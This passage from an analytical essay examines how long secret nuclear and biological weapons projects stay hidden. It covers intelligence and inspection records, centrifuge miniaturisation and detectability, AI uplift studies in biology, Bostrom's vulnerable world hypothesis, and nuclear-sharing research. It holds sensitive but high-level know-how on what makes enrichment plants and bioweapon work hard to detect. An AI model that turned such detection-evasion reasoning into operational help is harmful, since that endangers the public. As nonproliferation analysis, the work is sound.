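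Iran's work on the weapon itself took even longer to establish. The Amad Plan, a crash effort of the late 1990s and early 2000s, aimed to produce five nuclear devices that missiles could carry, according to the Washington Institute. Inspectors learned about parts of it over the following years, with only sporadic cooperation from Iran. In 2018, 15 years after the plan ended, Israel seized an archive that filled in much of what was missing, according to FDD (2025), a think tank that favours strong pressure on Iran.

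### What gave them away

Human sources exposed more of these programmes than technical surveillance did. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) explains why images alone are often not enough. Storage bunkers for nuclear weapons are distinctive and easy to find by satellite, but a government that wants to hide a stockpile will not put it in one. The main difficulty is knowing where to look, and a defector or a stolen file can reveal the location.

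Satellites are better at finding projects that require unusual work in the open. South Africa drilled shafts in the Kalahari Desert for an underground nuclear test. A Soviet satellite photographed the site in 1977, and the Soviet government told the United States. South Africa abandoned the test under diplomatic pressure but continued the programme.

Purchases have been a less reliable clue than one might expect. Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher then at Harvard, studied how well the United States, Britain and the two Germanys had tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He wrote in Good Authority that programmes that relied heavily on imports were typically harder to assess, even though foreign suppliers ought to leave a trail. British and American intelligence watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan buy parts abroad, but both still underestimated how far Pakistan had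 got. Foreign purchases did eventually expose Libya, which had ordered much of its programme from Khan's smuggling network.

Allies do not always share what they find. The Jewish Policy Center, an advocacy group, writes that Israeli intelligence surprised the Bush administration with evidence about Syria's reactor.

### How often do intelligence services get it wrong?

Researchers disagree about whether intelligence services tend to overestimate or underestimate nuclear programmes. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery examined US estimates of 16 countries' programmes, from Germany's in the 1940s to Iraq's in the 1990s. According to *Weapons grade*, Koch's 2010 magazine report on the work, the United States had overestimated nine of them, including those of Libya, North Korea and Iran. Koch gives no matching count of underestimates. Montgomery suspected that policy was distorting the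 analysis, because warnings about North Korea grew more ominous as relations got worse. An earlier conference version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), describes errors in both directions. Montgomery and Adam Mount published a later version in 2014.

Bollfrass came to nearly the opposite conclusion. By his count, British and American estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European services were wrong half the time. He found that the services' mistakes were usually underestimates, which had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

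Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each of them counted. If analysts wrote thirty sound reports and one alarmist one about a country, that could be a failure in a count of countries but a 97% success rate in a count of reports. The period matters too. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined close to 200 US assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% of those that could be tested were correct, but the assessments from the late 1950s were highly inaccurate and those from the 1960s were much better, apparently because analysts learned from their mistakes.

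None of these percentages shows how likely a hidden project is to escape notice. If 5 countries out of 100 have a secret programme, an agency that reports no programme anywhere will be right 95% of the time but miss all five programmes.

Even an agency that knows about a programme may be badly wrong about its progress. At the end of the Second World War, US intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Groves predicted it would take twenty years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

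Britain had similar trouble with India. In 1969 its Joint Intelligence Committee promised ministers six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale underground one. It added that India might prepare a simple demonstration at short notice and conceal it for some time. India set off its first device in May 1974, and ministers did not get six months' warning. Five months before the test, though, the committee had written that India might develop nuclear explosives for supposedly peaceful purposes, which is how India described the test. Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which describes this case, found that more information about a government's intentions did not necessarily make estimates more accurate. It also found that agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race.

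Bollfrass found that the larger and more complex a nuclear programme was, the less accurately the agencies judged it, and that programmes that produced electricity were especially hard to judge. Outsiders can easily see a big programme, but they may know every building and still be wrong about what it is for, because a civilian purpose can explain most of what they see.

### What inspectors can and cannot find

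Bollfrass found that stricter inspections were associated with better intelligence, even when inspectors only checked the accounts of declared sites. The inspectors' presence made it harder to use those sites for secret work. Baker's review of nuclear verification, written to draw lessons for AI treaties, shows how much inspectors can miss.

The standard IAEA agreements, in use since the early 1970s, require countries to declare all their nuclear material so that inspectors can account for it. According to Baker, no country has tried to divert a significant quantity from a site under these agreements. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead. Inspectors missed these, along with weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. But in North Korea, their first inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

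The negotiators had assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report secret sites. They also thought that few countries could manage all the steps from ore to bomb material, and that governments would refuse to let inspectors go wherever they liked. The discovery in Iraq changed their minds. Since the late 1990s many countries have accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of nuclear material.

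Baker finds no known major failure under the stronger system but calls it nearly untested. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a nuclear weapons programme while under it. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at all three suspected Iranian sites they sampled. That is encouraging, but even a system that catches only half of all cheats would have a 50% chance of catching the first. The lack of other attempts may mean governments expect the inspections to work.

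Inspectors still depend on tips from intelligence agencies to find secret sites, because they have no comprehensive search method of their own. The agencies also depend on inspectors, because an accusation from a rival's spies convinces few people by itself. Each can therefore delay the other. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in September 2007, and the IAEA took several more years to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

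### Programmes nobody found

The table can include only programmes that were discovered, which biases it towards shorter periods of secrecy. The five programmes with a single detection date stayed hidden for an average of seven years. Adding one that had already run undetected for 30 years would raise the average to almost 11.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear weapons programmes remain secret. Governments usually want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, and a weapon nobody knows about provides neither. Of the ten states that have acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. New leaders or new circumstances have also led Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya to reveal old programmes, at least in part.

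Both are good reasons to doubt that some country has a nuclear arsenal that nobody suspects. They are weaker for a programme that failed, because its staff have nothing to boast about. They are weaker again for biological weapons, because announcing them would mean admitting to a breach of the treaty. Biopreparat's managers therefore had reason to stay silent even when the work went well. A group that wants to use a weapon rather than deter anyone also has no reason to announce it. Baker's argument is therefore least reassuring about the actors that are the main concern in debates about misuse.

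### Does secrecy slow a project down?

Secrecy might make a hidden project less dangerous by making it less effective. Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor at Dartmouth, made the best-known argument for this in *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay for the Foresight Institute. He thought that science advances by trying ideas and removing errors, and that secrecy interferes with both. A newcomer with an unusual idea usually has to win support outside the hierarchy first, which is hard if nobody outside is allowed to know about the project. He also thought that some errors are "cherished" because powerful people have staked money or reputation on them. Critics can attack such errors in journals and at meetings when science is open, but in a secret project the argument becomes a political fight that the more powerful side tends to win.

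Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy leads to corruption. In his view, officials learn to use it to hide waste and protect their budgets, and others copy them when they see them get away with it. Because this takes time, he accepted that a new organisation set up in an emergency might do well in secret for a while. He believed that American wartime science would have gone quite differently if the United States had entered the Second World War with an old and well-developed secrecy system.

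The Manhattan Project fits his exception. It produced a bomb in three years, faster than any other country's programme, according to the Wilson Center's *Alexander H Montgomery*. But it still showed early signs of the problem he described. Its leaders prioritised avoiding political oversight at home over preventing espionage, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*.

Later programmes seem to support him more strongly. Every dedicated nuclear weapons project that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began between 1970 and the early 2010s had succeeded by the end of that period, after about seventeen years. Iraq worked in secret for nine years without producing a bomb. But besides the handicap of secrecy, the newer programmes faced export controls, and many belonged to countries with fewer experienced engineers and rulers who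 ran scientific work badly. The pre-1970 projects were mostly secret too, so secrecy alone cannot explain why the later ones were slower.

South Africa is a better test, because it kept its programme small and secret and still had a first device by about 1979, some five years after deciding to build one. It chose the simplest known type of bomb. Kantrowitz's own theory can explain this success. He wrote that careful planning may be enough when the intended advance is small, and that openness matters most for large leaps that need new research. Secrecy should therefore hinder projects least when they copy what others have already done, so working in secret may do little to slow imitators after a public first success.

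Kantrowitz's claim that secret organisations steadily decay is harder to confirm. Biopreparat had been running for fifteen years when Pasechnik defected, and by his account it was still producing dangerous new work, including antibiotic-resistant plague. Kantrowitz's example of an inefficient secret body was the US National Security Agency, which had objected to public research on codes. He took this as an admission that a handful of open researchers could find things that other countries' secret agencies would miss. Yet this old and very secretive agency already knew in the 1970s about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique that academics did not publish until around 1990. Secrecy probably makes ambitious research less efficient, but the record doesn't show that secret organisations inevitably decay.

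### How long does a hidden project have?

Two to six years is a reasonable estimate of how long a large nuclear site stays hidden, since Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor all fall within that range. This is close to von Neumann's "perhaps half a decade". Whole nuclear programmes have stayed hidden longer, nine years in Iraq and about seventeen in Iran, because early laboratory work needs no distinctive buildings. The one large biological programme stayed hidden for fifteen years. A single case cannot establish a rule, but it shows that the number of people involved is a poor guide to how soon outsiders will find out, and that it matters more whether the work can pass for something innocent.

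There is less evidence about small projects. South Africa employed only a few hundred bomb-makers, but the satellite detected their test site. A small group whose weapon needed neither a test site nor a large plant would give outsiders much less to find. None of these cases is a real precedent for the nanotechnology project that Phoenix feared, which might cost $10 million a year and produce a decisive weapon.

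A project's chance of finishing undetected also depends on how long it takes. Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance each year of finding a hidden project, so detection takes five years on average. A project that needs eight years has about a 17% chance of finishing undetected. If better tools cut the work to three years, the chance rises to 51%. Progress that makes a weapon quicker to build can therefore help a secret project succeed, even if the project is no harder to detect in any given year.

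Detecting a secret weapons programme doesn't stop it unless somebody acts. The CIA at first missed Israel's reactor near Beersheba, and other countries' intelligence services did worse, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*. By December 1960 a US intelligence report had identified the reactor and a plant for separating plutonium, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*. Israel still went on to build nuclear weapons, as did South Africa after a satellite found its test site. By contrast, Israel bombed Syria's reactor within months of identifying it. How long a programme survives therefore depends on politics as well as surveillance, and it may survive longer in a country with powerful friends.

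These delays could change as the tools for hiding and detecting weapons programmes improve. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates competition between technologies that help a country build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it. In the simulation, detection remains feasible if detection tools improve faster. In the "Transformative AI" scenario, the builders' tools improve almost exponentially and remove key obstacles to making a bomb, while detection improves in steps. For now, a country still needs a physical site to process its uranium. In June 2025, US and Israeli strikes heavily damaged Iran's declared plant at Esfahan, which converted uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. To convert more, Iran would have to build a new plant or start up one it had never declared, and Iran Watch expects either to increase the risk of detection.

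## Does waiting make a secret project smaller and cheaper?

According to Iran Watch, the centrifuges that Iran's secret plant at Fordow could hold need about 32,000 square feet, roughly the area of two professional hockey rinks. The wartime American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres, about sixty times as much. Uranium enrichment thus seems to confirm that a secret project gets smaller and cheaper over time.

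### Two ways to enrich uranium

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. Oak Ridge enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. Modern plants spin the gas in centrifuges.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, comparing wartime Oak Ridge with a later centrifuge plant. Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

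Oak Ridge produced much more than the cafeteria plant, so it is fairer to compare the methods per unit of enrichment work, the industry's measure of how much separation a plant has done. The electricity figures below come from the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, and the figures for power per square metre come from *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008).

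| | Gaseous diffusion | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per unit of enrichment work | about 2,500 kWh | about 50 kWh |
| Power use per square metre of plant | about 10,000 watts | about 160 watts |

Diffusion uses 50 times as much electricity as centrifuges for the same enrichment work, but also about 60 times as much per square metre, so the two methods should need roughly the same floor area for the same output. Besides saving a great deal of power, centrifuges work on a small scale. Diffusion needs such a long chain of equipment that even a modest plant is huge.

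A centrifuge plant is hard to detect. It uses about as much power per square metre as a food-service business, which Wood and colleagues considered too little for infrared cameras to pick out, and it can occupy an ordinary industrial building. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas leaks out, and nobody can detect the traces from more than a few kilometres away. *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* describes a small plant that covers about 500 square metres and uses about 200 kilowatts. Satellite images can show details of a plant that size, but analysts first have to know roughly where to look. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws about 650 times as much power as such a plant.

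Infrared may be more useful than Wood and colleagues thought. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery writes that heat probably revealed Kangson, a suspected secret enrichment site in North Korea. But Kangson may have been unusually large or warm, or the heat may only have confirmed what analysts already suspected.

A plant a third the size also needs about three times as long to do the same work. Iran Watch assumes that the risk of discovery depends on how conspicuous the work is and how long it lasts, since an insider might talk on any given day. If the full-sized plant needs one year and has a 20% chance of discovery in that time, the smaller one is less likely to be discovered overall only if its yearly chance is below about 7%.

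### Where the savings came from

Uranium enrichment plants became smaller because people kept developing centrifuges, not because they waited. American scientists tried centrifuges during World War II but could not make them reliable. The Soviet Union kept working on them with the help of Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war. After his release in 1956, Zippe repeated the work at the University of Virginia, which led to new centrifuges in the United States and at Urenco, a British, German and Dutch fuel company. A. Q. Khan later copied Urenco's blueprints for Pakistan.

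Governments paid for most of this work because they wanted bombs or reactor fuel. If they had all left enrichment alone after 1945, progress in other industries might eventually have produced a good centrifuge, but probably much later. In this case a secret project became cheap because governments developed the technology, whereas advocates of early development expect delay to have that effect.

After that, general progress mattered more. Kemp argues that the technology for making nuclear weapons has not changed, while ordinary countries have become better at manufacturing. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The footprint shrank once, by a large amount, and then more and more countries became able to build the smaller version. Phoenix instead forecast that the cost of nanotechnology would fall steadily.

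American officials predicted some of this. Early Atomic Energy Commission studies estimated that a country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and outside help to build a centrifuge plant, and would struggle to hide it completely, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. In 1960 the commission's staff recommended safeguards and secrecy, partly because West Germany was openly doing the world's most extensive centrifuge work. Officials therefore began working on controls based on a forecast, well before the technology had spread, but those controls did not stop Khan from copying the blueprints.

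### Kemp's study and the replies to it

Kemp (2014) concluded in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty states had no outside help and that several others could have managed without it. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives slightly different figures, with 21 programmes and 14 countries that succeeded "using only a minimum of technical and human resources".

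Programmes that developed a simple centrifuge themselves took two years on average, while Pakistan, working from plans Khan had stolen, took six. These times cover only the development of a working centrifuge design, and a bomb takes much more. Several of the successful countries, such as Italy and Sweden, had strong industries, so their record is weaker evidence of what a poor country could do in secret.

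Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, doubts that technology was ever the main obstacle to building a bomb, because projects that began after 1970 went slower than earlier ones when better access to technology should have made them faster. Hymans blames management. The early projects mostly let scientists run their own work, while many later ones belonged to rulers who interfered in technical decisions and promoted flatterers. Iraq spent about a billion dollars and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium. Lack of money doesn't explain the failures either, since the countries that failed were on average richer per person at the outset than those that succeeded. Hymans therefore rejects former CIA director George Tenet's claim that anyone with $100 million could become a nuclear power.

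Kemp partly agrees. He told MIT News that the hard part is knowing how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because they didn't know how. He expects bad management to stop only a few future programmes, whereas Hymans expects it to stop or delay most of them. Hymans has the better evidence on bombs, because the successes Kemp counts are mostly countries that built centrifuges but no bomb. But bad management doesn't reliably stop a bomb programme. China was poor, isolated and in turmoil when it built its bomb, and Hymans himself attributes its success to one general who protected the scientists from politics.

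Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation. Khan's plans were incomplete and didn't explain the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped a simpler design to follow them, and Libya and Iran inherited the same problems. Because the buyers all used the same parts, investigators who understood one programme knew what to look for in the others. American and British intelligence knew about the shipments to Libya by 2000.

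This explains well why buying a programme is slow and risky, but it is less reassuring about countries that build their own, which were faster and had no foreign suppliers to expose them. Montgomery answers that the countries that ask for help are usually those least able to manage without it. He also expects new tools to make less difference than people fear. For example, a building full of 3D-printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges.

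Cheap centrifuges increased the number of countries that could start a secret project far more than the number that did. Kemp says most countries that mastered centrifuges stopped short of building weapons, apparently content with having the option. Jenkins counts only nine members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that are known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining. All but Iraq and Syria gave it up well before they had a weapon, by choice or under persuasion.

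### Cheap DNA and scarce skill

Biotechnology fits the premise better, because its tools get cheaper for reasons unrelated to weapons. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing (reading) a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. By 2025 the manufacturer Ultima Genomics was advertising sequencing at $80 per genome. The cost of synthesizing a gene (making its DNA to order) fell more slowly, from several dollars per letter around 2000 to less than ten cents by the early 2020s. Medicine and basic research paid for nearly all of this progress, so a country that gave up all weapons work would hardly have changed the trend.

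But cheaper DNA meets only a small part of what a weapons programme needs. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, studied past programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and found that problems with people and organisation held them back more than problems with materials. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Even within the Soviet programme, a site with written instructions from another site still needed that site's experienced staff and years of adjustment to repeat its work.

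In her account, secrecy made this worse. Managers of hidden programmes kept teams apart and picked people for loyalty, so skills spread slowly and mistakes lasted. Kantrowitz had predicted much the same. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years without serious police interference, yet its biological attacks in the 1990s caused no known deaths. Its chemical attacks killed people, so the biological attacks did not fail for lack of intent.

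Past failures are weaker evidence if the skills are becoming less necessary. Companies now sell kits or services for many tasks that once took a specialist weeks, and a skill that a machine performs is no longer tacit. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that new techniques need new skills, and that somebody still has to notice when a result is wrong and work out why. The effect of AI matters so much here because a chatbot can help with that kind of troubleshooting.

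### Does AI replace the skill?

By 2025, AI had overtaken most specialists on written tests. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) consists of practical questions about problems in laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help a novice trying to make a biological weapon.

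*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through a series of laboratory tasks. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In a pooled estimate, its success rate was about 1.4 times that of the internet-only group, but the uncertainty range included a small disadvantage.

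*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them and beat experts on several tests.

In RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that analysts have long overrated tacit knowledge. They argue that people have often done difficult technical work from written guidance, and that AI models can already supply much of that guidance. The laboratory trial is evidence against the strongest version of this view, since almost nobody in either group finished. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much more capable. Its participants were also beginners working for eight weeks, and a trained biologist who lacks one or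 two skills may be more dangerous. The safest conclusion is that by early 2026 AI had sharply lowered the knowledge barrier but had lowered the barrier of hands-on skill much less.

### When one person is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the extreme case of this trend in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary history in which physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with ordinary household materials. Real nuclear weapons need material that is very hard to make, but nobody knew that until physicists worked it out.

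The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, states cannot reliably solve problems that need all of them to cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones.

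The more people are able to use a black ball, the more likely it is that somebody will. Suppose each person able to use one has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that somebody does is then about 1% a year if ten thousand people are able to, and about 63% if a million are.

Developing the technology early serves no purpose if nothing short of watching everybody would control it. The danger would never end, so succeeding five years earlier would only add five years of it. The responsible project would also have no secret to protect, because the news that the technology is possible may be enough to enable everyone else to build it.

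Delay gives people more safe years, and they might use some of them to find a defence or build better institutions, but any constant yearly risk still adds up to near certainty if it lasts long enough. Bostrom doubts that the world could give up technological progress as a whole and prefers to slow the dangerous parts while speeding up the protective ones. He also considers very intrusive policing, including a device that everyone would wear so that officials could step in before an attack, but he acknowledges that such a system could become a tool of tyranny. He does not claim that his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and nobody has shown that any technology would let one person with ordinary equipment cause mass destruction. Weapons that destructive have so far required more people or more specialised equipment.

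### Esvelt's case for delay

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, thinks biology could come close. His 2022 report for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy is titled *Delay, Detect, Defend: Preparing for a Future in which Thousands Can Release New Pandemics*. He thinks the scarce resource is knowledge of which viruses could cause a pandemic. Once scientists publish credible evidence that a particular virus could, everyone with the right training has that knowledge, so a well-meant discovery could suddenly give many people the ability to start one.

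Esvelt therefore wants to delay that knowledge in particular, while the rest of biology carries on. He proposes a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test ban, that would forbid experiments meant to find out whether a virus could cause a pandemic. Laboratories doing risky work would have to insure against catastrophe, and companies that make DNA would screen their orders. He also proposes routinely sequencing sewage and other samples to find any genetic material that is spreading exponentially, even if nobody has seen it before. His defences include comfortable, reliable protective equipment for essential workers and lighting that kills germs in indoor air. He puts less faith in vaccines, because an attacker could release a virus in many places at once and it would spread before vaccines were ready.

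Early development would add little to this plan. The detection and defences Esvelt wants would work against almost any pathogen, so engineers can build them without a dangerous example to study. The falling price of sequencing also helps defenders by making sewage monitoring cheaper.

Many virologists object to the ban. They argue that finding dangerous viruses in nature helps health agencies decide where to look and which vaccines to prepare, and that natural pandemics have killed millions of people while deliberate ones remain hypothetical. Esvelt answers that nobody can properly test a vaccine against a virus that isn't yet infecting people, so early discovery speeds up vaccine development less than virologists suggest. How the two risks compare depends largely on how many people could carry out an attack. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right about the skill required, Esvelt's estimate of "thousands"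 may be far too high, at least until automation or AI can make up for missing skill.

A test ban would also be difficult to enforce. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly developed them through its Biopreparat program. Secret violations would matter less for a test ban than for an arms treaty, because a laboratory that never publishes its results does not give thousands of strangers the means to cause harm, although its own government might still use those results.

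The most awkward objection to delay is that the tools will keep improving, so if the knowledge gets out in twenty years instead of now, many more people may be able to use it. Delay is a good policy only if governments use the time to build defences, and many governments' interest in pandemic preparation faded after COVID-19. But publishing early would not help governments prepare. It would only give the knowledge to today's smaller group of capable people before the defences exist.

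### When a technology becomes easier to watch

Some technologies have instead become more expensive and harder to develop in secret. More than twenty companies made the most advanced computer chips in the early 2000s, but by the early 2020s only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still competing to do so. A leading factory costs well over $10 billion. To print the circuits, it needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each generation of chips has raised the minimum size of a competitive project and made the work more visible, so a government would have found it easier to make the most advanced chips secretly in 1990 than today.

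Commercial uranium enrichment for reactor fuel has also become concentrated. The World Nuclear Association lists three major producers plus China's CNNC, and says high costs and strategic sensitivity keep others out. This concentration does little to expose a secret weapons plant, which can do without these suppliers, has no need to compete on price, and can use old, inefficient machines.

DNA synthesis falls in between. A fairly small number of companies make most of the synthetic genes that laboratories order, so a rule that covered them all would reach most customers. If benchtop machines that make DNA became cheap and capable enough, laboratories could use them to avoid the rule, unless the machines' makers built in screening.

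### What decides the pattern

The size of the smallest project that could build a dangerous version matters more than the size of the project needed to build the best one. Advanced chip production is easy to monitor because old factories cannot make new chips at any price, whereas 1960s centrifuge designs are good enough to enrich uranium for a bomb. If a crude version of a technology is dangerous, restricting the most advanced version to a few companies offers little protection.

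How much restraint can achieve depends on whose work makes a technology cheaper or easier to hide. Biologists and drug companies will make synthetic DNA cheaper whatever weapons makers do, so refusing to work on weapons does not keep the tools expensive. Uranium enrichment, however, became easier to hide largely because governments worked on it. With technologies like that, less early development would probably have delayed the date when a small secret project became possible, and a faster start would have brought it forward.

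It also matters whether the last scarce ingredient is physical or a piece of knowledge. Uranium has to pass through machines, which take up space and time even when they are small. Knowledge can spread all at once, and nobody can take it back. That is why Esvelt wants to delay a discovery, while Kemp, who thinks the discovery was made long ago, wants to influence countries' motives. AI has some of both features, because the leading systems need scarce chips but matching an older system takes less and less computing power.

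The first nanofactory would be difficult to build, like an advanced chip plant, but once it could copy itself, it would be easier to hide than any centrifuge. Waiting might keep the first one difficult to build, but whoever built it would have to decide whether to share it.

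## Does sharing a technology remove the motive for secret projects or spread the means?

Phoenix and Treder expected that few people would build their own nanofactory if they could legally have a restricted one. Nobody can test this prediction on nanofactories, but governments have offered each other a similar deal over nuclear power since the 1950s.

In December 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this into a formal bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build any and to accept IAEA inspections. In return they kept the right to civil nuclear technology, and the recognised nuclear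 powers promised to help with it and to negotiate towards disarmament.

Access alone probably doesn't explain this restraint. H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), a forum of scholarly reviews, describes newer research that portrays the United States and the Soviet Union as colluding, for less than noble reasons, to keep other countries from getting the bomb. If countries held back partly because both superpowers pressed them to, their restraint is weak evidence that reactors had satisfied them.

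Civil and military nuclear technology also overlap. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for a bomb. Any power reactor produces plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel. The treaty allows its members to own both enrichment and reprocessing plants. India, which never joined, used a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water to make the plutonium for its 1974 test. It had bought its reprocessing equipment in the United States and Europe, when most suppliers assumed that anyone separating plutonium wanted it for fuel.

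### Does civil help lead to weapons programmes?

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann thought that India was part of a pattern. His paper *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, to share civil nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the odds. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

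Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, contains an earlier version of the study with effect sizes. Its statistical model estimates the chance that a country without a weapons programme starts one in a given year, controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, military disputes, alliances, democracy and trade. Each additional agreement raised that chance by 11%. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when the study dates the start of its weapons programme. The dissertation puts the resulting increase in Argentina's chance of starting one at 88%, but compounding eight increases of 11%, as the model implies, gives about 130%.

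Fuhrmann gives two reasons for the link between civil nuclear help and nuclear weapons. Civil help leaves a country with trained people and equipment, which make a bomb easier to build. It may also make the country want one, because engineers who have learned to do most of the work are tempted to finish it. South African officials attributed their country's bomb to a "technological can-do mentality".

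The 11% increase per agreement cannot hold for every country. Japan had 122 agreements by 2000, and compounding 11% that many times would multiply its chance of starting a weapons programme more than 300,000-fold. Japan never started one, and neither did Belgium, with 93 agreements. Fuhrmann argues that civil help makes a weapons programme more likely but not certain, which is reasonable but doesn't explain why India started one and Japan did not.

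Four critics replied in the same journal in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had already distinguished "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapon design, bomb material, or enrichment or reprocessing plants, from all other nuclear help. He found that the 12 countries that had received sensitive help since 1950 were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but found no such effect for ordinary civil help. France, for example, gave Israel sensitive help from 1958 to 1965.

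The dissertation attributes Kroenig's result for ordinary help to a crude measure. He recorded only whether a country had ever received help with a reactor, while Fuhrmann counted how much help it had accumulated. The causation could also run backwards, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civil agreements. Fuhrmann tested for this and still found an effect, though no statistical test can show what a government secretly wanted.

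### Miller's reply

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Dartmouth political scientist Nicholas Miller compared countries that had a power reactor running or under construction with countries that did not.

| | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb, since 1954 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
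| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of seeking a bomb in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

Countries that build power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which could explain why the top row seems to support Fuhrmann. Once Miller allowed for these differences, the odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year were 40% higher for countries with an energy programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Countries with a developed industrial base had about seven times the odds of those without one. In seven of the nine versions of the analysis Miller ran, countries with an energy programme had slightly lower odds.

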